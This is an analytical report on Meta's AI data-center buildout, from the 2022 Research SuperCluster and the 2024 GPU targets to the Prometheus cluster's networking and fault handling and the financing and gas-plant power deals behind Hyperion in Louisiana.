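# Meta's AI computing buildout: the Research SuperCluster, Prometheus and Hyperion

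## What Meta announced, from the 2022 Research SuperCluster to gigawatt campuses

Meta Platforms, the American company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the world's largest owners of AI hardware. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that Meta held roughly a tenth of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Meta uses some of that hardware to train and run general-purpose models such as its Llama family, and much of the rest for recommender systems, which determine the posts and advertisements each user sees.

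In January 2022 Meta announced the AI Research SuperCluster (RSC), a single machine planned to have 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced two much larger projects: Prometheus, at about one gigawatt of electric power, and Hyperion, at up to five. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

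### Why one model needs thousands of chips

Meta planned to use 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train Llama 3 405B, a model it released in 2024, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, performed about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic would take one H100 about 3,000 years, or 16,384 of them 67 days.

A single chip also has too little memory. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each they take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. The engineers therefore split the model across 128 GPUs. Eight GPUs in one server shared the work of each layer, and sixteen such servers held successive groups of layers. 128 of these 128-GPU blocks processed different text at the same time, and after each step they had to combine their results before any could continue.

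This is why the wiring matters nearly as much as the chips, and why a single failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, the engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. A company's total number of GPUs is also a poor guide to the largest model it can train, because the GPUs training a model have to be in one cluster, a group connected by a network fast enough for them to share a job.

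### Planned, owned, running, allocated

Reports on Meta's computing often confuse four quantities. Planned chips are those the company has said it will get. Owned chips have arrived, though some may still be in storage or in an unfinished data center. Running chips have power and can take jobs. Chips allocated to frontier AI are the running chips that train or serve models close to the most capable of their time, rather than rank posts and advertisements. The count for one category can be several times the count for another.

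Chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI does this by dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Meta itself has confused this measure with a count of chips. In a June 2024 post on cluster maintenance, it gave its plan as "600,000 GPUs", when the target it had announced was computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s.

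### The Research SuperCluster

Since 2017 Meta's researchers had used a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs that ran 35,000 training jobs a day. In early 2020 the company decided to design a new one from scratch. Kevin Lee and Shubho Sengupta of Meta presented the result on 24 January 2022 in *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster*. Meta wanted a machine that could handle models of over a trillion parameters and up to an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of training data. Its planned uses included translation, detecting harmful posts, and the metaverse, the virtual worlds that Meta then saw as the next major computing platform.

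The first phase of the Research SuperCluster had 760 Nvidia servers with eight A100s each, or 6,080 GPUs. The servers were connected by InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, through two layers of switches with enough capacity for every server to send data at full speed at once. About 230 petabytes of storage and cache supplied the servers with data. In early tests, a language model with tens of billions of parameters finished training in three weeks, compared with nine weeks on the older systems.

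Meta published a plan for RSC and, sixteen months later, a result. Lee and Sengupta had promised 16,000 GPUs, storage that could deliver 16 terabytes per second and would grow to an exabyte, and the fastest AI supercomputer in the world by mid-2022. In May 2023, later than planned, Meta (2023) announced that the second phase was complete. The GPU count and storage speed matched the plan, and bulk storage was a little over half an exabyte. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the network had three levels of switches instead of the two in the original design. Meta now called the machine "one of the fastest" rather than the fastest.

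RSC also let researchers train on data from Meta's own services, whereas the company's earlier research machines had used only public data sets. Meta reasoned that a model cannot learn to spot harmful posts without seeing many real ones. It cut the cluster off from the internet and allowed traffic in only from its production data centers. Data stayed encrypted until just before training, when the system decrypted it in memory, and Meta regularly deleted both data and keys. Meta also conducted a privacy review before importing any data. The first version of its post suggested that reviewers would always confirm the data had been anonymized. Four days later, Meta amended the post to note that some audio, images and video cannot be fully anonymized and would need other safeguards.

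The best-known job run on RSC is the training of LLaMA 65B, the largest of Meta's first family of openly shared language models. Training took 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, an eighth of the finished machine. At the published speed of 380 tokens (word fragments) per second per GPU, that works out to the stated 1.4 trillion tokens. The other GPUs were free for translation, speech and theorem-proving projects, and Meta described RSC as a place for many projects at once.

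RSC was small by later standards. Meta rated it at almost 5 exaflops (5 quintillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 312 trillion operations per second for each of its 16,000 A100s. The A100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it worth a little under a third of an H100. The full cluster comes to about 5,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

### From 24,000 to 100,000 chips

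On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents including its other GPUs. Fortune (2024) interpreted the precise number as a recruiting pitch, since top researchers go where the scarce chips are. He repeated both figures to investors on Meta's February 2024 earnings call, which gives them more weight than a social media post alone.

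In March, Meta (2024) described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each that differed only in their network. One used InfiniBand, and the other used RoCE, a form of Ethernet that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Meta (2024) explained in June that its earlier RoCE clusters fitted the company's production systems but had never gone beyond 4,000 GPUs, while its InfiniBand clusters had reached 16,000 but were separate from production. Its engineers therefore built both and compared them. At first the large clusters performed badly, with network use ranging from 10% to 90% of what the hardware allowed. Changes to job placement and traffic routing brought it back above 90%, the level that small clusters reached without any tuning.

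The two clusters together held 49,152 GPUs, about 14% of the H100s that Meta planned to have by December. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on the RoCE cluster, using at most 16,384 GPUs, which was two thirds of that cluster and less than 5% of the planned H100s. Meta used the rest of the fleet for other work, and described dozens of clusters running thousands of training jobs a day for hundreds of teams.

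On 30 October 2024, Zuckerberg told investors during Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s", larger than anything he had seen reported elsewhere. Any lead over rivals was small, since according to Epoch AI the first 100,000 chips of Colossus, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been running since September. Meta has since said that its largest RoCE cluster has 129,000 GPUs, and this appears to be the same machine. To house it, Meta emptied five neighboring data centers that were still running live workloads, according to Oladimeji's *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (2025).

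A training run does not necessarily use all of a cluster that size. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. According to Epoch AI, the run used 32,000 H100s. That is twice as many as Llama 3 405B used, and about a quarter of the cluster.

### Did Meta meet the 2024 target?

Epoch AI estimates that Meta had roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, a range that includes the target of nearly 600,000. But Epoch also has separate figures for chips owned, running and allocated, and whether Meta met the target depends on which figure is used.

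| Quantity at the end of 2024 | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | nearly 600,000 | – | Meta, March 2024 |
| Owned | 829,000 | 658,000 to 1.05 million | Epoch AI |
| Running | 562,000 | 368,000 to 778,000 | Epoch AI |
| Allocated to frontier AI | 248,000 | 124,000 to 480,000 | Epoch AI |

Meta probably passed the target by a wide margin if Zuckerberg meant chips that the company would own. If he meant chips in operation, as Fortune reported ("online in its datacenters"), the odds that Meta met it are slightly worse than even. The comparison also assumes that Meta and Epoch AI count chips the same way. Meta didn't explain in its March post how it converted other chips into H100 equivalents, and it may have left out hardware that Epoch AI includes, or weighted it differently.

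Estimates of chip purchases offer a second check. Analysts put Meta's H100 deliveries in 2023 at 150,000. Fortune (2024) reported in December that the research firm Omdia estimated Meta's 2024 purchases at about 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. The total is about 374,000, above 350,000, although some of the late deliveries would not have been running by the end of the year.

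The "other GPUs" included 173,000 MI300 chips that Meta bought from Nvidia's rival AMD in 2024, according to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia* (2024). Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta's AMD stock is 220,000 H100e. Adding that to the 374,000 gives 594,000, very close to what Zuckerberg promised. The match is partly luck, because the interval on the AMD figure alone runs from 152,000 to 320,000, and the sum leaves out every older Nvidia chip.

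The outside estimates also disagree. Epoch AI puts Meta's Nvidia chips alone at 603,000 H100e, about 230,000 more than the Hopper purchases account for. Older A100s could fill that gap only if Meta owned more than 700,000 of them, which seems unlikely. Either Omdia counted too few chips or Epoch AI's central figure is too high; the low end of its interval, 448,000, is much easier to reconcile with the purchases. In August 2025, a Meta researcher put the company's Nvidia stock at over 600,000 H100e in *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025), but his slide cited the March 2024 post, so he may only have been repeating the target. Still, both outside estimates exceed 350,000 H100s, so it is reasonable to believe that Meta bought what it said it would.

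### Prometheus, Hyperion and what a gigawatt buys

On 14 July 2025 Meta switched from describing its buildout in chips to describing it in power. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, that the company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for "superintelligence" (AI that outthinks people). In the passage quoted by TweakTown, he said Meta was building "several multi-GW clusters". The first, Prometheus, would come online in 2026, and Hyperion would be able to grow to 5 GW "over several years". Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division formed that year to develop Meta's frontier models, would have the most computing power per researcher in the industry.

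The post's wording left Prometheus's size ambiguous. New India Abroad (2025) called it a multi-gigawatt data center. Carroll (2025), in *Meta’s Prometheus and Hyperion Superclusters Aim for Multi-Gigawatts*, wrote that it would surpass 1 GW. Capacity's *Zuckerberg* (2025) put it at 1 GW and placed Hyperion in Louisiana. Three days before the post, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, had described Prometheus in *Meta Superintelligence* as a 1 GW training cluster in Ohio.

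Epoch AI's per-chip power estimates can be used to convert a gigawatt into a number of GPUs. Epoch estimates 2,090 watts of IT power for each GB200, from the Nvidia generation after the H100. That covers the chip and its share of the surrounding computing equipment, but not cooling.

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 478,000 GB200s

478,000 × 2.53 H100e each ≈ 1.2 million H100e

That is about twice Meta's whole target for 2024 and about 240 times RSC. Much of the growth since RSC comes from better chips. RSC's GPUs would draw about 15 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for A100 servers, so a gigawatt is only about 67 times as much power. A gigawatt of H100s, at 1,453 watts each, would give 688,000 H100e.

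The result depends on whether the gigawatt includes cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for the chips. Carroll's phrase, "power draw", could mean either. When Epoch AI interprets such figures, it allows for total power between 1.1 and 1.7 times IT power, which would reduce the 1.2 million to between 0.7 and 1.1 million. The same arithmetic gives Hyperion about 6 million H100e at 5 GW, but this is only an illustration because Meta will fill most of the site with chips newer than the GB200.

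Such an announcement is good evidence of what Meta intends, and it gives a date and a size that can be checked later. RSC and the 2024 purchases suggest that Meta's chip counts deserve some trust. The announcements are weaker evidence of delivery, because "online" can refer to the first hall of a campus or the last. In October 2025 Dan Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president, said that Prometheus was already running, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025), though it had not yet reached its planned gigawatt. The July post's only information about how the computing would be used was the promise about researchers. Epoch AI could not convert that promise into a number of chips, because Meta did not say whom it counts as a researcher or whether the figure includes full-sized training runs.

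## How Prometheus works, from Meta's engineering reports

By October 2026 Meta had finished the first phase of Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, and had used it to train its Muse models, including the frontier Muse Wonder family introduced that month. *Inside Prometheus*, by four Meta engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), puts the machine at "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and its full size at about a million. Two years earlier the site had been an ordinary data center running web traffic.

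### Old buildings, rented space and tents

A traditional Meta data center building has power for at most a few tens of megawatts. Meta usually groups five or more of these buildings into a region, but even a whole region has only a small fraction of a gigawatt. Meta (2025) explained that it therefore built Prometheus from several existing buildings, space in neighboring colocation facilities (data centers that a landlord runs for tenants) and weatherproof tents.

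The tents give up some safety margin for speed. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute, Talent, and Data* describes very light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup diesel generators, and says Meta might even have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) puts the building time at about three months.

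Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), a running record of the site based on satellite images, regulatory filings and drone video, lists 18 tents. Five of them had roofs by January 2026 but were still idle at the end of August because a gas power plant had not yet started. In infrared video from 31 August, the roof vents of four other tents were hot and those of two more were cold. Epoch AI had found no tent in operation in its May images. Meta had released Muse Spark, an earlier model in the family, in April, so any training it did for that model at New Albany probably took place in the permanent buildings.

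The basic unit of Prometheus is a group of 72 GPUs, joined so tightly by Nvidia's short-range NVLink connections that software can treat them as one very large chip. For the GB200, Meta spread each group over two racks of 36, a design it calls Catalina. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta did this because the extra room let it give every GPU its own ordinary processor and 800 gigabits per second of network capacity, twice as much as in Nvidia's standard design. Prometheus already uses a second Nvidia platform, and a third, Vera Rubin, is due soon.

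These chips run too hot for air cooling alone. Prometheus has closed-loop liquid cooling, which recirculates the same liquid, but Meta's traditional buildings have no liquid supply for the racks. In those buildings, Meta placed four cooling cabinets beside each 72-GPU group. Liquid carries heat from the chips to the cabinets, where fans blow the heat into the room.

### How separate buildings work as one machine

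The network has four levels, and each GPU has less capacity at each successive level. NVLink handles traffic within a group of 72 GPUs. Within a building, data leaving a group passes through up to three layers of switches. Meta uses two designs for this part of the network. Its Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric holds data back until the receiving end has room for it. In its Non-Scheduled Fabric, machines send data immediately through switches with little memory.

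The third level is backend aggregation, a layer of large switches that joins the building networks. Meta described it in February 2026. A building's network typically has about 4.5 times as much capacity as its links to this layer. If every GPU in the building sent data outside at once, each would get roughly 180 of its 800 gigabits per second. Meta accepts this because it can arrange a job so that most traffic stays inside the building.

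At the top, a central hub connects the campuses. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, describes Prometheus as 27 data centers on six campuses, five within 6 km of each other and the sixth 75 to 80 km away. It puts the hub's capacity at about 22 petabits (22 million gigabits) per second, enough for at most 27,500 GPUs to send data between campuses at full speed.

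Long cables also need switches with more memory. When a switch's memory is nearly full, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and the data already in the cable has come through. Over 80 km that takes about 800 microseconds. At 800 gigabits per second, 80 megabytes arrive on a single link in that time, and the switch loses whatever it can't store. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers for backend aggregation and simpler ones close to the GPUs.

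The design is still changing. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, October 2026) describes Meta's first liquid-cooled network rack, whose switches carry twice as much data as the previous generation. It also describes regional backbones for distances too long for backend aggregation.

### What distance rules out

According to Kan and colleagues, a message takes 1 to 10 microseconds inside one of the building networks. Over 100 km of fiber it takes at least 500 microseconds, however good the switches are, because light in glass travels only about 200 km per millisecond. At that speed, a message takes at most about 30 microseconds to travel between any two of the five neighboring campuses and about 400 to reach the distant one.

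Whether such a delay matters depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other. GPUs that share the work of a single layer exchange results many times in every training step, and would be idle much of the time if each exchange took half a millisecond. Groups of GPUs that each train a full copy of the model can combine their results once per step. A step on a very large model can take seconds, so the limited network capacity between sites is likely to be a bigger obstacle for these groups than the delay.

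In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Kan and colleagues conclude that Meta can keep this work synchronized within one region, but has to let more distant sites work without waiting for each other. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, is much easier to distribute across sites. Many groups of GPUs can generate attempts independently, send back the results and collect an updated model from time to time, so a delay of half a millisecond hardly affects them.

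Lee and colleagues write that all million GPUs will one day function "in lockstep". Kan and colleagues' account makes it doubtful that all of them will run a single pretraining job, but the phrase could describe a shared pool of machines running several kinds of work.

### When a GPU fails

Engineers measure the effect of faults by goodput, the share of a cluster's time that produces useful training progress. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for Muse Wonder's pretraining and above 90% for its reinforcement learning. The runs averaged one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, and firmware fixes and other changes have since lengthened the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

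A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so the time between interruptions shrinks as a job grows:

47,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,000 GPUs ≈ 5.9 hours

47,000 GPU-hours ÷ 100,000 GPUs ≈ 28 minutes

This assumes that any fault stops the whole job. How much time a stop wastes depends largely on checkpoints, saved copies of the job's state from which it can restart. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives Meta's production settings: a checkpoint every 250 seconds, one minute to detect a fault and six minutes to restart. On average a fault comes halfway between two checkpoints, so a stop wastes about nine minutes. A job that stopped every 28 minutes would lose about a third of its time.

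Those nine minutes also give a rough idea of the size of the Muse Wonder run. Goodput of 85% would require about an hour between stops. At one stop per 47,000 GPU-hours, that means no more than about 47,000 GPUs. If Meta used many more, it must have recovered faster or kept the job going through some faults. The estimate is only rough because the settings are for Meta's clusters in general, not for this run.

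Repairs take about a day, so Meta keeps spare GPUs ready. In the arrangement that Quirk and colleagues found best, 64 of each group's 72 GPUs work and eight are spares that replace any that fail. Without those eight, one fault could put all 72 out of use, and Meta would need to hold 8.6% of its groups in reserve instead of 1.4%. This arrangement leaves a lot of hardware idle. For a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs, Quirk and colleagues calculate that only 68.5% of all GPU time goes into productive work. They count idle spares as waste, while the 85% for Muse Wonder is for a single run and probably leaves them out, so the two figures are compatible.

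Training software can also drop only the copy of the model that failed. If Llama 3 405B had been trained this way, 127 of its 128 copies would have kept running after a fault, and training would have slowed by less than 1% until the missing copy returned.

Prometheus would need something like this at its planned size. At one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a million GPUs would have a fault about every three minutes, the same rate that Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives for a million H100s. A job that lost nine minutes to each fault would make no progress.

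For comparison, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of the 2024 Llama 3 run. The 419 already mentioned were unexpected, and the other 47 were planned.

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

21.2 million ÷ 466 ≈ 46,000 GPU-hours per interruption

That is almost the same as Muse Wonder's 47,000, but excluding planned interruptions raises the Llama figure to about 51,000. Lee and colleagues call their number an "overall" mean, which suggests but doesn't confirm that it includes planned stops. Depending on the definition, reliability per GPU either stayed flat between the two runs or fell slightly, and the later fixes raised it above both Llama figures. Ardestani and colleagues rate a GB200 at about 2.4 times the training speed of an H100, so the newer chips still get more done between stops.

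Meta chose which runs to write about, and both of these produced models that it released. Its abandoned runs may have gone less smoothly.

### One 150-megawatt piece of the build

The most detailed account of hardware on this scale is the paper by Ardestani and colleagues at Meta. It describes 83,000 GB200s in five traditional buildings of about 30 megawatts each. The paper doesn't name the site, but calls it part of a larger one-gigawatt AI cluster, which fits Prometheus.

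Power limited the size of the cluster more than the supply of chips did. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, and at that setting the 150 megawatts could run 74,000 of them. Capping each chip at 960 watts slows it by about 4%, but the same power can then run 86,000 chips, and the cluster trains about 11% faster. Meta chose the 960-watt cap but installed slightly fewer than 86,000 chips because of other limits, such as the number of ports on its network switches. The same power could have run 108,000 H100s, with about half the total training speed.

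The planners also assumed that the parts of a rack would rarely all peak at once. They allotted about 98 kilowatts to each pair of racks, although a pair could in theory draw 144. After installation, Meta measured some power to spare and raised the cap to 1,020 watts per GPU, which increased speed by another 2% to 3%.

Large training jobs create a further problem for the electricity grid. Tens of thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, so the whole site's power draw surges and drops. To keep demand steady, Meta has the GPUs do unneeded arithmetic while they wait. This can use up to 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%.

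Other software monitors the electrical equipment. When a switchboard or panel comes within 3% of its limit, the software gradually lowers the power of the GPUs connected to it. It starts with less important jobs and spreads the cut across many GPUs, because slowing just a few would make the other GPUs on the same job wait for them.

Even this paper omits the power draw of several components as confidential, and it describes test workloads without naming the Meta models trained on the cluster.

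### A million GPUs need more than a gigawatt

The 83,000-GPU cluster can be used to check the size Meta now plans for Prometheus. Dividing its 150 megawatts by 83,000 gives 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the network, storage and supporting servers. At that rate, a million GPUs would need 1.8 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's general estimate of 2,090 watts per GB200, cited earlier, gives 2.1 GW. Both are around twice the gigawatt that Meta announced in 2025 and repeated as recently as February 2026.

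| Size of Prometheus | Power | GB200s at 2,090 watts each |
|---|---|---|
| Running on 31 August 2026, estimate by Epoch AI | 471 MW of IT power | 225,000 |
| Projected for the third quarter of 2028 by Epoch AI | 1,022 MW of IT power | 489,000 |
| Full size according to Lee and colleagues | 2.1 GW of IT power (calculated) | 1 million |
| Expanded plan according to Kan and colleagues | more than 3 GW | more than 1.4 million, if all of it is IT power |

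The phrase "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Epoch AI's estimate in the first row suggests the low end, and using the 1.8 kilowatts from Meta's own cluster raises the count only to about 260,000. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI infers power from cooling equipment and has to guess which chips are inside.

Kan and colleagues' figure for the full plan fits Meta's target quite well. They report that Prometheus has grown from about 1 GW to more than 3 GW within two years, but don't say whether that includes cooling. With cooling and other building loads, 2.1 GW of IT power would total between 2.3 and 3.6 GW.

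Epoch AI's projection reaches only half the target. The two groups of analysts may be counting different buildings. Each lists 27, but Epoch AI places all 27 in the New Albany Business Park, while Kan and colleagues include the campus 75 to 80 km away. If Epoch AI is right about New Albany, Meta still has to find room and power elsewhere for about half a million GPUs.

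## Hyperion and its power supply, from contracts and public records

Hyperion stands on former farmland in Richland Parish, a rural county in northeastern Louisiana. Outside investors paid for most of its buildings, and the local utility needs the state's permission to build power plants for it. Hyperion therefore has more documents on record than Prometheus. Contracts and permits are stronger evidence than an announcement because they show what Meta must pay for and what the state allows, but they come years before any computer runs.

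### From $10 billion to $50 billion

In December 2024 the project was a $10 billion data center with 4 million square feet of floor space, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. By October 2025 the price was $27 billion. On 13 July 2026 Meta raised it to more than $50 billion for a 5 GW site, as Stan (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, reported. The figure was still $50 billion at the start of December, in Alford and Jacobs (2026), *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*

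These prices leave out most or all of the chips. The $27 billion covered buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, calls the July figure an infrastructure budget. A Wall Street Journal article from November 2025 gives a rough chip price: xAI needed $18 billion for 300,000 of them, or $60,000 each. At the earlier estimate of 478,000 GB200s per gigawatt, Hyperion could hold about 2.4 million, and filling it would cost far more than building it:

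2.4 million × $60,000 ≈ $144 billion

The rise since 2025 probably reflects a bigger site more than cost overruns. In August 2025 Meta told regulators that it might need 2.2 GW. If the $27 billion was for a site of that size, the cost was about $12 billion per gigawatt. At $50 billion for 5 GW, it is about $10 billion per gigawatt.

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 GW under construction, much less than 5 GW. This consisted of three 400-megawatt buildings, which they call the largest in the world, and three standard 100-megawatt ones. They do not describe any part of Hyperion as operational. Press reports give 2036 as the completion date for the whole site.

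The power plants suggest a similar split. Meta wants ten gas plants totaling 7,540 megawatts to support about 5,000 megawatts of computing. At that ratio, the three plants that Louisiana has approved would support 1,500 megawatts, which matches what Meta is building. The other 3,500 megawatts depend largely on seven plants that still need approval.

### Who owns Hyperion, and who owes the money

Meta will lease the Hyperion campus from a joint venture that it announced on 21 October 2025 (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta still manages the construction and the property.

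Most of the money comes from bonds. The main public account of them is Miller's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), filed on behalf of the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which oppose the power deal. A company called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% interest and fall due in 2049. The bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them. The filing sometimes describes Beignet as the joint venture and sometimes as the holder of the 80% stake, but in both cases Beignet, not Meta, owes the money.

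Meta's rent will pay the interest, repay the bonds and give Blue Owl a return. The lease starts in 2029 and runs for four years, with options to extend it to 20 years in all, until the bonds fall due in 2049. Meta could therefore leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, before the bonds are fully repaid.

To reassure them, Meta guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves, the owners have to try to sell the site. The proceeds go first to bondholders and then to Blue Owl, and Meta pays any shortfall up to a cap. For example, if bondholders were owed $20 billion and Blue Owl $4 billion, and the site sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion, or the amount of the cap if that was lower. The credit rating agency S&P judged that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt "in most plausible cases".

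Critics object that this keeps a very large obligation off Meta's balance sheet. According to the Wall Street Journal article, which Miller attached to the motion, the lease doesn't count as a long-term liability because Meta can leave every four years. Meta had just borrowed $30 billion in its own name, roughly doubling its debt. On $27.3 billion, the arrangement costs about $295 million a year more than borrowing at the 5.5% yield on Meta's comparable bonds. IEEFA's *Entergy's Meta-pocalypse* (2026), a slide deck critical of the project, notes that Meta's auditor listed the sale as a "critical audit matter". Auditors use that term for items that required especially difficult judgment, and it does not mean that they found an error.

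Meta justifies the structure by the speed and "long-term strategic flexibility" it provides. That helps a company unsure how much computing it will want in 2033, but it doesn't resolve the accounting complaint. The guarantee leaves Meta with much of the risk that AI demand will fall, so investors who look only at Meta's reported debt will underestimate what Hyperion could cost it.

### The first three gas plants

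Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, will supply Hyperion's electricity. On 20 August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's elected utility regulator, voted 4–1 to let Entergy build three 754-megawatt gas plants for $3.2 billion. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that two will be beside the data center and one north of Baton Rouge, and that the plants and power lines would take three to four years to build. Large industrial customers, including Dow and ExxonMobil, warned that Hyperion would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by about 30%.

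Entergy skipped the usual competitive bidding. Its vice president Larry Hand told the commissioners that "we needed to move fast" to win Meta. In exchange, Meta accepted a minimum bill that covers the full annual cost of the three plants for 15 years, even if it uses little power. It also agreed to pay for 1,500 megawatts of solar power, with or without storage. Another $1.2 billion of substations and lines, also at Meta's expense, did not need the commission's approval, according to BIZ Magazine.

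Entergy plans to spread the cost of the plants over 30 years. If it recovers the same amount each year, half of the $3.2 billion will still be unpaid when the contract ends. Meta has the option to extend the contract three times, by five years each time. If Meta leaves early, it owes a termination fee, but the commission's staff and Entergy tried and failed to get it to agree to a fee that would cover the full cost. Kunkel (2025), a consultant who testified for the opponents, estimated that other customers could have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars, and potentially billions.

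Entergy responds that the plants would still be used, since it would otherwise have to build new ones to meet growing demand. This is plausible for three plants but harder to believe for ten, as Kunkel argued in later testimony, because Entergy would then have far more capacity than its other customers could soon use.

The customer in the electricity contract is Laidley LLC, a company that Meta created for the project. Meta guaranteed Laidley's promises as its parent, but the Blue Owl deal made Beignet the parent instead. Miller argued in January 2026 that the guarantee might no longer be enforceable, and that Meta could now leave after four years instead of 15.

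The second claim confuses Meta's four-year lease with Laidley's electricity contract, which still lasts 15 years. The first claim is more serious, because Laidley and Beignet have few assets besides the data center. But Meta's guarantee may not have lapsed when Laidley changed owners. That depends on the guarantee's wording, so Miller asked the commission to require a legal opinion. The commission declined to investigate, according to *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*, a statement from Earthjustice, the law organization that represents both groups.

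### Seven more plants

In March 2026, Entergy and Meta agreed on a second, much larger package. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) estimates that all ten plants together could power more than 5 million homes.

| | First package | Second package |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3, with 2,262 MW | 7, with 5,278 MW |
| Estimated cost of the gas plants | $3.2 billion at approval | $12.9 billion |
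| Solar power that Meta would support | 1,500 MW | up to 2,500 MW |
| Other additions | one 500-kilovolt line and a substation | batteries at three sites, about 240 miles of 500-kilovolt lines, more output from existing nuclear plants |
| Electricity contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | approved in August 2025 | vote due on 16 December |

The cost of each plant rose from about $1.1 billion in the first package to $1.8 billion in the second. The most detailed breakdown comes from an opponent, Arbaje (2026), whose *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks*, for the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists just over $15 billion of construction in the current case, including two batteries and a 150-mile power line. He adds that the expected cost of the first package had risen to $4.4 billion by May.

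Entergy describes the second package as "paid for by Meta" and expects it to save other customers about $2 billion over 20 years, on top of $650 million from the first. The savings come from Meta's contribution to fixed costs, such as storm repairs, that existing customers would otherwise pay alone. Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president for data centers, said Meta had worked with Entergy so that other customers "aren't paying our costs". Governor Jeff Landry called the terms a precedent that "should become the norm".

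Entergy forecasts $30.4 billion in revenue and $28.5 billion in costs over 20 years, a gain of $1.9 billion. If Meta does not renew its contract, the gain falls to $991 million, and a cost increase of only 3.5% would erase it. Entergy did not test what would happen if Meta used less power than planned. It has not publicly disclosed how heavily it expects the data center to use its grid connection.

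Entergy's other customers are particularly exposed to fuel-related costs. Meta's minimum bill covers construction, Entergy's profit, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance, but not fuel, major maintenance or the fee for reserving space on gas pipelines. Entergy spreads those costs over all its customers, including Meta. If Meta used less electricity than planned, the others would pay more of the fixed pipeline fees.

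Even if Meta stays for the full 20 years, Entergy will not have recovered all of its construction costs. It plans to recover the cost of the four Richland plants over 20 years and the cost of the other three over 32. Entergy estimates that it will have recovered about three quarters of the total cost of the plants and batteries when the contract ends, which Arbaje calculates would leave around $3.4 billion. If Meta left sooner, Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge its other customers for the remaining cost. It would have a reason to do so, since regulators let it earn about 9.7% on what it builds.

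Neither side has shown that its outcome is the likely one. Meta's payments could lower bills if it uses Hyperion heavily for decades. But the protection is weakest when it matters most, during a slump in AI demand, when Meta would want to leave and Entergy would struggle to sell the power to anyone else.

### Does Meta's guarantee cover everything it causes?

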